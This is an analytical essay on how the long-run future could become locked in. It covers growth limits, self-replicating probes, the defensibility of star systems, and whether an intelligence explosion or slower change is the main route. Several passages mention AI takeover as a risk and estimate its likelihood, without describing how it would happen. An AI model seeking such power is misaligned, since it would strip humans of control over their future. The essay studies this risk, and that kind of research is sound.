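People have been farming for longer than 8,200 years. If we compressed the history of a billion-year civilisation into a single day, 8,200 years would take up less than a second. Even at 0.1% growth a year, the economy would reach the same size in about 160,000 years, or 14 seconds of that day. To spread the same growth over the whole billion years, the economy could double only once every four million years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers readers who don't see why such a distant limit matters. He tries to think like an observer billions of years old, to whom today's rate of growth has only just begun.

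The limits on energy are closer. According to an analysis Karnofsky cites, energy use growing by 2.3% a year would equal the Sun's output in 1,400 years and that of all the stars in the galaxy combined in about 2,500. Expanding into space could not sustain that rate indefinitely. Even if settlers spread in all directions at the speed of light, the volume they had reached after t years would be proportional to t³, so its annual growth rate would be about 3/t, which is 2% after 150 years and less than 0.04% after 8,200.

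### Growth without more matter

Karnofsky assumes that output depends on physical resources. Some readers objected that creative people could keep making life better without using more material. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky accepts that this is conceivable, since people might discover an experience they valued 10⁷¹ times as much as everything the world now produces in a year.

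To show how strange this would be, Karnofsky supposes that the best second of your life was worth a year of world output. He then imagines that every atom in the galaxy is a person living a year made up entirely of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this moves the date by only 116 years.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better still.

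Karnofsky doesn't claim to have proved that this is impossible. But he thinks people who understood their own values well enough to create such experiences would quickly arrange matter in nearly the best possible way, instead of improving the arrangement by 2% a year for thousands of years. This is a convincing case that growth will end, but a much weaker case that change will end, because people could write new songs and start new religions every year without being 2% better off than the year before.

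Growth could slowly decline to zero, explode until it runs into the limits, or end in a collapse. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach the limits within about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, within 20 years. Karnofsky expects that once growth stopped, people would be concerned with how to divide what they had, since nobody could count on a larger total to make up for a smaller share.

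### After the last invention

If the technological completion conjecture is right and development continues, even a civilisation that advances slowly will eventually reach technological maturity. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks technology would disrupt society less and less as that point approached, because fewer discoveries would remain. Rulers could also forecast events much better and manage the floods, droughts and diseases that have helped bring down past regimes.

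People can change their minds without new technology. The Roman emperors who adopted Christianity in the fourth century had much the same technology as the emperors who had persecuted Christians. After technological maturity, people could still convert, quarrel over who should rule or abandon their allies.

Suppose two kinds of regime are possible, and each has a 0.1% chance every year of giving way to the other. The end of invention might keep that chance constant, but it wouldn't make it zero. After 1,000 years, the original kind of regime would have a 57% chance of being in power. After 5,000 years, the chance would be almost exactly 50%, whichever kind came first. So the end of invention could help fix the future, but only if something else made such changes extremely unlikely. AGI-run institutions might do this within a society, and MacAskill suggests that settling space could protect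 a society from outsiders.

He argues that star systems may be defence-dominant, meaning that they take far fewer resources to hold than to seize. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage on Earth, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. At technological maturity, there would be no new weapons left to invent. If defenders had the advantage then, whoever owned a star system could keep it indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first allocation.

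### How cheaply settlement could begin

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Machines would first take Mercury apart and use the material to surround the Sun with mirrors and solar collectors. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Energy from those panels would lift material into space to make more collectors, which would then power the lifting of more material. Even with a five-year delay between mining material and using it, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

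Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself and anything else in its stored plans. In Armstrong and Sandberg's main design, the replicator weighs 30 grams. Launchers that stay behind would accelerate the probe, but it would need its own rocket to slow down. A fusion rocket that could stop it from 80% of the speed of light would bring the launch weight to 15 tonnes. Launching two such probes towards each of about 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's output. With a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980, it would take 11,400 years of that output.

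The plan depends on very advanced automation. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature and automate any task. People could do hardly any of the work of dismantling Mercury, so machines would have to build, repair and run nearly all the other machines. The replicator would also need AI that could turn an unfamiliar asteroid into a factory after a journey of millions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak tree, though it has soil, air and water to draw on. They treat AI and self-replicating machines as plausible "over the next few millennia", so they don't rely on an intelligence explosion.

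They consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a tiny grain could destroy a probe, so they allow for 40 probes per galaxy at that speed. The number required rises exponentially with the density of dust, so with ten times as many dangerous grains, the furthest galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes each. Settling the Milky Way requires much lower speeds, so MacAskill's argument about star systems could hold even if this larger plan failed.

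### Dividing up the stars

The first allocation of star systems could follow very different rules. Suppose one country has 70% of the world's wealth and 20% of its people, and can launch probes long before anyone else. If star systems belong to whoever arrives first, it could get nearly all of them. In an auction, it could afford about 70%. If governments negotiated equal shares for every person, it would get 20%. On MacAskill's argument, any of these shares could last as long as there were stars to own.

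An auction would turn a temporary lead in wealth into a permanent one, although the sellers could divide the proceeds equally. Negotiated shares could be fairer, but powerful countries would probably demand at least what they expected to get without a deal. MacAskill also warns that people might choose a principled method of allocation that was misguided. Auctions and negotiated shares both require somebody to stop unauthorised launches, because one group that broke the agreement could claim a great deal of territory. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that even a government that wanted to leave the universe empty might first send out "police probes" to stop others from settling it.

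A first-come rule rewards the fastest probe more than the earliest launch. If one country launched probes at half the speed of light and a rival launched at 99% of it a century later, the rival's probes would overtake the first country's about 100 light-years from Earth, in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light-years across. Launching first matters much more once nobody can build a faster probe. Even then, the first replicator to arrive might need decades to build industry, and a rival that landed in the meantime could fight it on nearly equal terms.

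The method of settlement also affects how closely settlers resemble the people who sent them. If settlers spread from star to star, competition can favour the fastest expanders at each new colony. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes go straight to distant galaxies and then spread within them, so there could be as few as two steps between the original civilisation and its furthest colonies. That leaves much less opportunity for selection to change the colonies' values.

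### Whether owners could keep what they held

In a 2026 video, Rob Wiblin presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two equally advanced civilisations, each occupying a whole galaxy, 2.5 million light-years apart. An attacker firing lasers would see each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Lasers could hit stars, whose movements are predictable, but not habitats that kept changing course at random. Projectiles could steer towards a habitat, but if they travelled at 90% of the speed of light, a defender who noticed the launch would have more than 250,000 years to prepare. The defender would only have to push the projectiles slightly off course.

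Invasion ships would do even worse. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's explanation that they would have to carry fuel for braking and point their exhaust at the defender while slowing down, perhaps for thousands of years. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures give an idea of the added weight, since their fusion probe weighs half a million times as much as the replicator it delivers.

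However, MacAskill's argument concerns star systems, which can be much closer together. If an enemy four light-years away launched a projectile at 90% of the speed of light, the defender would have about five months between seeing the launch and being hit. At 99%, it would have two weeks. Wiblin notes that the defender's advantage grows with distance, so a strong advantage between galaxies doesn't guarantee one between neighbouring stars.

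*Colder Wars* argues that attackers would have the advantage in a war between star systems. They could come from any direction and throw comets, asteroids or even moons at a planet. They might use a comet from the victim's own outer system, or steal one from a third party, so the victim wouldn't know whom to punish. Deterrence would then fail, and every civilisation would have a reason to strike first.

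The moons are the least plausible part of this. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to half the speed of light would take the Sun's entire output for about 25,000 years, even with perfect efficiency. Accelerating Halley's Comet to the same speed would take only two or three hours of that output, and the comet would still devastate a planet. Identifying the attacker is also a serious problem. *Colder Wars* admits that it is unclear whether lasers on a planet would defeat an asteroid defended by its own lasers. Its argument is strongest for a civilisation that lives on a few planets, since billions of moving habitats would be much harder to destroy.

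Satellites are a small present-day example of the same principle. Inkstick argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit towards defence, presumably because the network can survive losing a few of them. It also stresses that such balances change with technology, so MacAskill's argument depends on defenders having the advantage at technological maturity, not just before it.

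*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of Millidge's analysis, accepts that defence probably wins between galaxies but objects that he assumes two equal opponents. The assumption matters a great deal to whether an allocation of space could be permanent. Even if an attacker needed ten times a defender's resources to win, an owner of 20 star systems could combine their resources against a neighbour with only one, then move on to the next. Small owners would need allies or a defensive advantage far greater than ten to one.

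Defence-dominance also wouldn't prevent change from inside. MacAskill imagines the first machines at a new star building radio telescopes to receive instructions from home. An enemy that could forge those instructions could take over the star system without sending a ship, and a persuasive ideology could also spread by radio. A stable border keeps a society's values fixed only if the society can also protect them from its own members and from outside messages.

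### Alien neighbours

The rivals Hanson expects in roughly a billion years are "grabby" aliens, civilisations that keep expanding. He doesn't derive the figure in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, and it depends on how common such aliens are. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that aliens from about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had started launching probes at half the speed of light two billion years ago. We see no sign of them, which suggests that expanding civilisations are rare or started late, though Armstrong and Sandberg note that quiet probes could already be here.

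If Hanson is right, no human or AI power could expect to have the whole reachable universe to itself forever. But aliens could end its monopoly without taking the territory it already held. If defence is as strong between galaxies as Millidge thinks, the two civilisations might stop expanding where they met.

### What an explosion would change

None of this requires an intelligence explosion. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would be using 1% of the Sun's output after about 1,200 years. They could then power Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes with 25 days of that energy. The automation would have to exist by then, but it could have arrived gradually over many centuries.

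An intelligence explosion could allow probes to set out to settle the galaxy within decades rather than thousands of years. It couldn't shorten the journeys much, since crossing 100,000 light-years at 80% of the speed of light takes 125,000 years. But if nobody could overtake the probes or dislodge the settlers, the launch would determine who would eventually own most of the galaxy.

The speed of progress would therefore matter most for who launched the probes. An explosion could put one country or company so far ahead that its replicators had time to fortify each star before any rival arrived. With slower progress, several countries would probably be able to launch at about the same time, and they would have longer to agree on how to divide the stars. Any agreement would still have to hold until the launch, and a country that expected a poor share might launch early.

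## Comparing the routes

A launch that settles who owns most of the galaxy could come within decades of an intelligence explosion or after centuries of ordinary growth. Which is the main route to a fixed future depends on whether "main" means that it comes first, accounts for most of the probability, is necessary, or determines what kind of future results.

### Which route comes first

If an intelligence explosion happens, it will probably happen before gradual change has settled much about the long-run future. The evidence from 2026 suggests a chance of roughly one in ten to one in three that a software explosion begins by about 2030. Competition between values could take centuries to have much effect, and an economy growing at 2% a year wouldn't reach its limits for thousands of years.

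An intelligence explosion might only finish what an earlier event began. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a dictator who keeps extending a short hold on power until AGI arrives and makes it permanent. A well-informed observer would have become much less uncertain about the long-run future earlier, when the dictator first took over. Writing for Forethought, MacAskill says it already seems possible to start such a process, although the technology to complete it doesn't exist yet.

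An ordinary coup could be the first event to sharply narrow the futures humanity can reach, even if an intelligence explosion is the first to make anyone's rule permanent.

### Which route accounts for most of the probability

Some invented figures show why this question has no single answer. Suppose an explosion has a 50% chance of happening this century, and would fix the future in 70% of cases. It then fixes the future with a probability of 35%. In the other 65% of cases, suppose slower change has a 10% chance of fixing the future in each century, starting with this one. After n centuries, the explosion's share of all the probability that the future has become fixed is

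0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ))

The table also shows what happens if slower change has only a 1% chance per century.

| Time from now | Future fixed (10% per century) | Explosion's share | Future fixed (1% per century) | Explosion's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 42% | 84% | 36% | 98% |
| 10 centuries | 77% | 45% | 41% | 85% |
| 100 centuries | almost 100% | 35% | 76% | 46% |
| No limit | 100% | 35% | 100% | 35% |

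The explosion's share falls over time because in this example it has only one chance to happen, while slower change has another chance every century. Slower change overtakes it after about 730 years if its chance is 10% per century, or about 7,700 years if it is 1%. Two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about the main route if one is considering this century and the other the next ten thousand years.

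The horizon would matter much less if an explosion could happen at any time. Suppose that in every century an explosion fixed 20% of the futures that were still open, and slower change fixed 10%. The explosion's share of the fixed futures would then be two-thirds after any number of centuries. So the falling share in the table depends on the assumption that an explosion will happen this century or never.

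Baumann (2019), in *How can we influence the long-term future?*, guesses that the chance of reaching a steady state within 1,000 years is less than 50%, assuming humanity doesn't go extinct. That fits the table's total of 41% but not its total of 77%. He was sceptical at the time that advanced AI would arrive soon, and AI has improved enough since then that he might now choose a higher figure.

### Why a small chance is enough

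The bottom row of the table is the same for both rates, and would be the same if the chance were one in a million per century. It relies on the argument by Finnveden and colleagues in *AGI and Lock-in*, published by Forethought, that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state should eventually enter one. The explosion still accounts for 35% of the probability, and slower change eventually accounts for the rest.

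The result is different if the chance of slower change fixing the future falls quickly enough. Suppose that chance is 10% this century and halves every century after that. Slower change would then only ever fix about 19% of the futures that the explosion had left open. The explosion would always account for at least 74% of the fixed futures, and the future would stay open forever in 53% of cases.

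Finnveden and colleagues also give reasons to expect people will keep trying to make things permanent. A libertarian group might want lasting protection against interference with anyone's freedom. People who don't know what they want from the future might still want to protect the conditions in which their descendants could work it out. Nearly everyone might agree that a weapon capable of ending civilisation should never be used, which requires an arrangement that never fails.

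Wealth makes these projects easier to afford. Finnveden and colleagues imagine a society that AI has made rich enough to pay for a very stable institution while everyone still lives in great comfort. But slow growth would eventually have a similar effect, because an economy that grows by 2% a year becomes a thousand times larger in 350 years. Finnveden and colleagues think disagreement is a much larger obstacle than cost.

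Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values might even stabilise without much effort if there were no major technologies left to invent, people no longer aged, and anyone could easily give AI any goal. AI systems with different goals would also have to be equally good at gaining resources, so that competition didn't favour some goals over others. None of these conditions requires an explosion, though an explosion could bring them all about much sooner.

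The split in the example also depends on whether we credit the explosion with its later effects. Of the 65 percentage points left for slower change, 15 come from worlds where an explosion has happened but hasn't fixed the future. These worlds would have very advanced technology, and would probably be more likely to fix their future in each later century. If we credited the explosion with those cases too, its eventual share would be 50% instead of 35%.

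### Whether an explosion is necessary

An intelligence explosion is necessary only if nothing else could fix the long-run future. Powerful countries could sign a treaty and have AGI enforce it, people could gradually lose their influence to AI, or settlers could divide up star systems that nobody could take from them. Hanson thinks MacAskill hasn't shown that slower change could lead to a lasting takeover, but defending the claim that an explosion is necessary would require showing that all three routes are impossible.

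A weaker claim, that the future is unlikely to be fixed this century without an intelligence explosion, is more plausible. If slower lock-in has a 1% chance per century, the explosion accounts for 98% of the chance that the future becomes fixed this century. On those figures, it would still be wrong to say that the future will never be fixed without an explosion.

The need for AGI is also different from the need for an explosion, though the two are easy to confuse. The argument that institutions could last millions of years relies on AGI throughout, so it doesn't directly support the idea that a society without AGI could sustain such institutions. Finnveden and colleagues say that the right combination of other technologies might be enough, but they don't describe one.

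### Bringing lock-in forward and changing who decides

An explosion could fix the future in many cases without making it more likely to become fixed eventually. If slower change has a constant chance of fixing the future each century, every future in the example becomes fixed in the end, and an explosion only makes this happen sooner. Without an explosion, the average wait would be ten centuries at a 10% chance per century, or a hundred centuries at 1%.

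Over a shorter period, the explosion makes lock-in more likely. If slower change has a 10% chance per century of fixing the future, the chance that the future is fixed within 1,000 years is 77% with the possibility of an explosion and 65% without it. The explosion accounts for 45% of lock-in by that date but adds only 12 percentage points, because slower change would have fixed most of the same futures by then. If the chance from slower change is 1% per century, the possibility of an explosion raises the 1,000-year total from 10% to 41%.

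Bringing lock-in forward by 1,000 years makes little difference by itself to a civilisation that lasts a billion years, but it matters a great deal if it changes who makes the decisions. Suppose the future must end up with power either shared or concentrated, and the chance of concentration is 80% if an explosion fixes the outcome and 50% if slower change does. With the earlier figures, the possibility of an explosion raises the overall chance that power ends up concentrated from 50% to 60.5%, without changing the chance that the future eventually becomes fixed.

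MacAskill and Assadi similarly distinguish between changing when lock-in happens and improving what gets locked in. Governments could delay lock-in by limiting the computing power used for AI, making space treaties expire unless countries renew them, or temporarily banning claims to territory in space. To improve what gets locked in, they could divide control of AGI among several countries and encourage people to think about their values before deciding anything permanent. Delay is most useful if people spend the extra time on such improvements.

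The world could become safer and still end up with a worse future. In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, there is a 1% chance that terrorists will kill everyone with bioweapons this century. A world government would reduce that risk to zero, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If a future in which humanity survives without a world government is worth 100, the expected value of the future is 99 without a world government and 95 with one.

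Nick Bostrom has suggested a reason why such differences might not matter much. Many civilisations that turned out good enough might keep improving until they were close to the best possible. If nearly every surviving civilisation did this, the main question would be whether humanity survived, and it would matter little which country or company came out ahead.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that a permanent dictator might discover what was morally best and not care, or might avoid learning about it so as not to change. Different groups could also divide space between them, so that one region did very well while another was filled with temples to one group's preferred god. Neither possibility shows that most civilisations would fail to improve, but together they make it hard to be confident that it doesn't matter who wins, especially if lock-in happens before the winners have had much time to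 think.

### How much could be settled this century

Writing for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value. He bases this estimate less on human extinction or an AI takeover than on institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, and the ability to design new beings or modify oneself.

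Self-modification is the least familiar of these. MacAskill imagines a religious believer who chooses to become permanently certain that the religion is true, whatever the evidence. A political extremist might do the same with loyalty to a party, and ordinary people might feel pressure to make themselves incapable of holding views their neighbours found repugnant. Such choices could be hard to reverse, since someone who chose always to obey a particular teacher might also choose to keep wanting to obey. If these people lived indefinitely and held power, their private choices could determine much of what happened to everyone else.

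Extinction contributes less to fixing the long-run future than one might expect, partly because another species or aliens could replace us. MacAskill's estimates imply that if most other mammals survived, the chance that human extinction would leave this part of the cosmos without a civilisation is less than about a quarter. Extinction still matters, because a civilisation built by other beings could be much better or worse than ours.

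The one-third figure is the expected fall in the variance of the future's value, which can differ from the probability that the future becomes completely fixed. The two are equal if the century has a one-in-three chance of settling everything that affects the future's value and otherwise settles nothing, provided the future is worth the same on average in both cases. But the expected variance could also fall by a third if the century were certain to settle a few important things and leave the rest open, as a world government with a fixed list of basic rights might do.

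The figure is also not an estimate of what an explosion will do. MacAskill thinks explosive technological progress is more likely than not after AGI, which is why he expects so many of these developments within one lifetime. But most of them could also happen slowly. If AGI arrived this century and improved gradually, governments could still use it to enforce a constitution or a treaty. MacAskill's figure is a judgement, not a calculation from separate probabilities, so we can't infer from it how much he would lower it if he became convinced there would be no explosion.

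MacAskill and Assadi say that lock-in this century is reasonably likely and at least as likely as extinction. The comparison with extinction doesn't by itself imply that lock-in is likely, since someone who put the risk of extinction at 2% could accept it by putting lock-in at 3%.

### Whether anyone can steer the outcome

An event can determine the long-run future without giving anyone much chance to influence how it turns out. Baumann imagines an altruist in 1700 who knows that the industrial revolution is coming. The altruist would still struggle to find a way to steer its outcome. The same could be true of an intelligence explosion if the outcome depended on a few engineers and officials whom nobody could identify in advance.

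This question is part of the wider hinge-of-history debate about whether people alive now have an unusually large influence on the long-run future. Baumann thinks we should start out sceptical, because we may be biased towards overestimating our importance. If civilisation lasts another 10,000 centuries and one of them matters far more than the others, a century picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that one.

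But if lock-in has the same chance of happening in each century until it does, it is more likely to happen in this century than in any later one. If that chance is 10%, for example, the probability is 10% for this century, 9% for the next, and 8.1% for the one after that. Nobody knows whether the real chance is anywhere near 10%. Humanity has already lived through thousands of centuries without locking in its values, though people in nearly all of them lacked the technology to do it.

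Baumann also points out that the pace of change could rise sharply. An explosion might then compress thousands of years of history into a few decades, so people alive today could influence the end of a process that would otherwise have continued long after their deaths. If a steady state is far away, values could change many times before it arrives, and most of our influence on them would be lost. He therefore thinks it makes sense to prepare for the cases in which we have influence, even if they are less likely. He admits that this resembles a Pascalian wager, in which a large enough prize justifies acting on a small chance.

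In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding questions whether fast change offers the greater opportunity to influence the long-run future. Values could also become locked in when growth is slow, and he thinks attempts to influence them might then be more likely to succeed and less likely to do accidental harm. If a 10% effort in a fast scenario reduced the chance of a bad outcome by one percentage point, and the same effort in a slow scenario reduced it by three, the slow scenario would deserve more of the effort unless it was less than a third as likely as the fast one. Vinding argues only that there are good reasons to doubt the usual focus on fast scenarios, not that slow ones are the better choice.

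He adds that if a single AI system will end up in control, influencing it would be enormously valuable, but it is hard to identify that system in advance. When many systems share power, laws and social norms can affect all of them at once, so nobody has to guess which one will prevail. However, laws can also change back, and over several centuries opponents would have many chances to undo a reformer's changes.

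In an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the AI researcher Ben Garfinkel discusses lock-in separately from the problem of giving AI the right goals, and also considers what follows if progress is smooth. The separation is useful because smooth progress may affect the two problems differently. It could make AI safer by letting developers learn from small failures, but a government could use the same lessons to make AI loyal to itself. Smooth progress might therefore make an AI takeover less likely without stopping people from using AI to stay in power.

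### Which worlds survive

The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on the kind of world it would have ended, as Trammell (2018) points out in *Which World Gets Saved*. He compares a world in which people eventually become peaceful with one in which human anger always leads to more wars. Preventing an asteroid impact is equally likely to save either kind, but preventing a nuclear war mostly saves the violent kind.

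Suppose 70% of possible worlds are peaceful, with futures worth 100, and 30% are violent, with futures worth 10. A world saved from an asteroid is worth 73 on average. If war would destroy 1% of the peaceful worlds and 20% of the violent ones, a world saved from war is worth only about 19 on average. Preventing war is still worthwhile on these figures, but it would be harmful if the violent futures were sufficiently worse than nothing.

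The same reasoning applies to fast and slow progress. A world that gets through a sudden intelligence explosion only because a few people intervene at the last minute may have reckless companies and weak governments, and may soon fail at something else. A similar rescue could have more lasting value if progress were slower and institutions were also improving. This supports Vinding, who cites Trammell's argument, but only if slow worlds tend to have better institutions.

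The opposite effect applies to worlds that didn't need rescuing. If a society handled a very fast explosion without a coup, a war or an AI takeover, it was probably unusually competent, because the task was so hard. A society that did the same over 20 years had an easier task, so its success is weaker evidence of competence. MacAskill and Mia Taylor take this into account in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which compares what people could achieve if AI arrived sooner or later.

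### Short and long timelines

MacAskill and Taylor consider cases in which AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They leave aside how likely each date is and ask how much good a given effort would do if that date were right, which they call leverage. For work to prevent an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. For work to improve the future in other ways, it is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

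To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, they each multiply four probabilities. The first is the probability that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling almost everything. The others are the probabilities that the world avoids other catastrophes, that enough people with good values have power, and that those people then reflect and bargain well. Here are the results, on a scale where 1 means that none of these things goes wrong.

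| AI research fully automated by | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic, mainly because he thinks it much less likely that people with good enough values will have power. But both give 2035 the highest figure. On their estimates, someone working to prevent a takeover would have to reduce the risk by 29% to 54% more in the 2027 case than in the 2035 case for the earlier date to offer more leverage. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but this doesn't change the order.)

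Taylor's figures also show how timing could change who ends up in control, and so lead to a very different future, even if the level of risk is similar. She estimates about a one-in-four risk that a handful of people take control in both the 2027 and 2045 cases. In the 2027 case, nearly four-fifths of that risk comes from a coup in the United States after it has become dominant. In the 2045 case, about nine-tenths comes from China becoming dominant. This share is so large because she thinks Chinese dominance is five times as likely as in the 2027 case and would lead to extreme concentration of power half the time.

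These numbers are guesses. MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have put 2027 ahead on a different day, and they are more confident in the method than in the results. They expect slower progress after a later start, but all three of their cases include an intelligence explosion, and the dates span less than 20 years. So the comparison can't settle whether Vinding is right about change that takes centuries.

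MacAskill and Taylor think that for people who already understand the field and can start work immediately, preventing an AI takeover probably offers the most leverage if full automation is only a few years away. Funders may have more leverage if it is closer to ten years away, because money is hard to spend well quickly. For work on improving the future in other ways, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour planning for ten years or more, since a takeover would be less likely and people would understand the problems better.

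More time would also allow the groups doing this work to grow. MacAskill and Taylor say that the effective altruism community, which funds and carries out much of it, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large after eight years. But many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading AI companies, and they would probably lose much of the influence this gives them if governments took over the projects or China took the lead.
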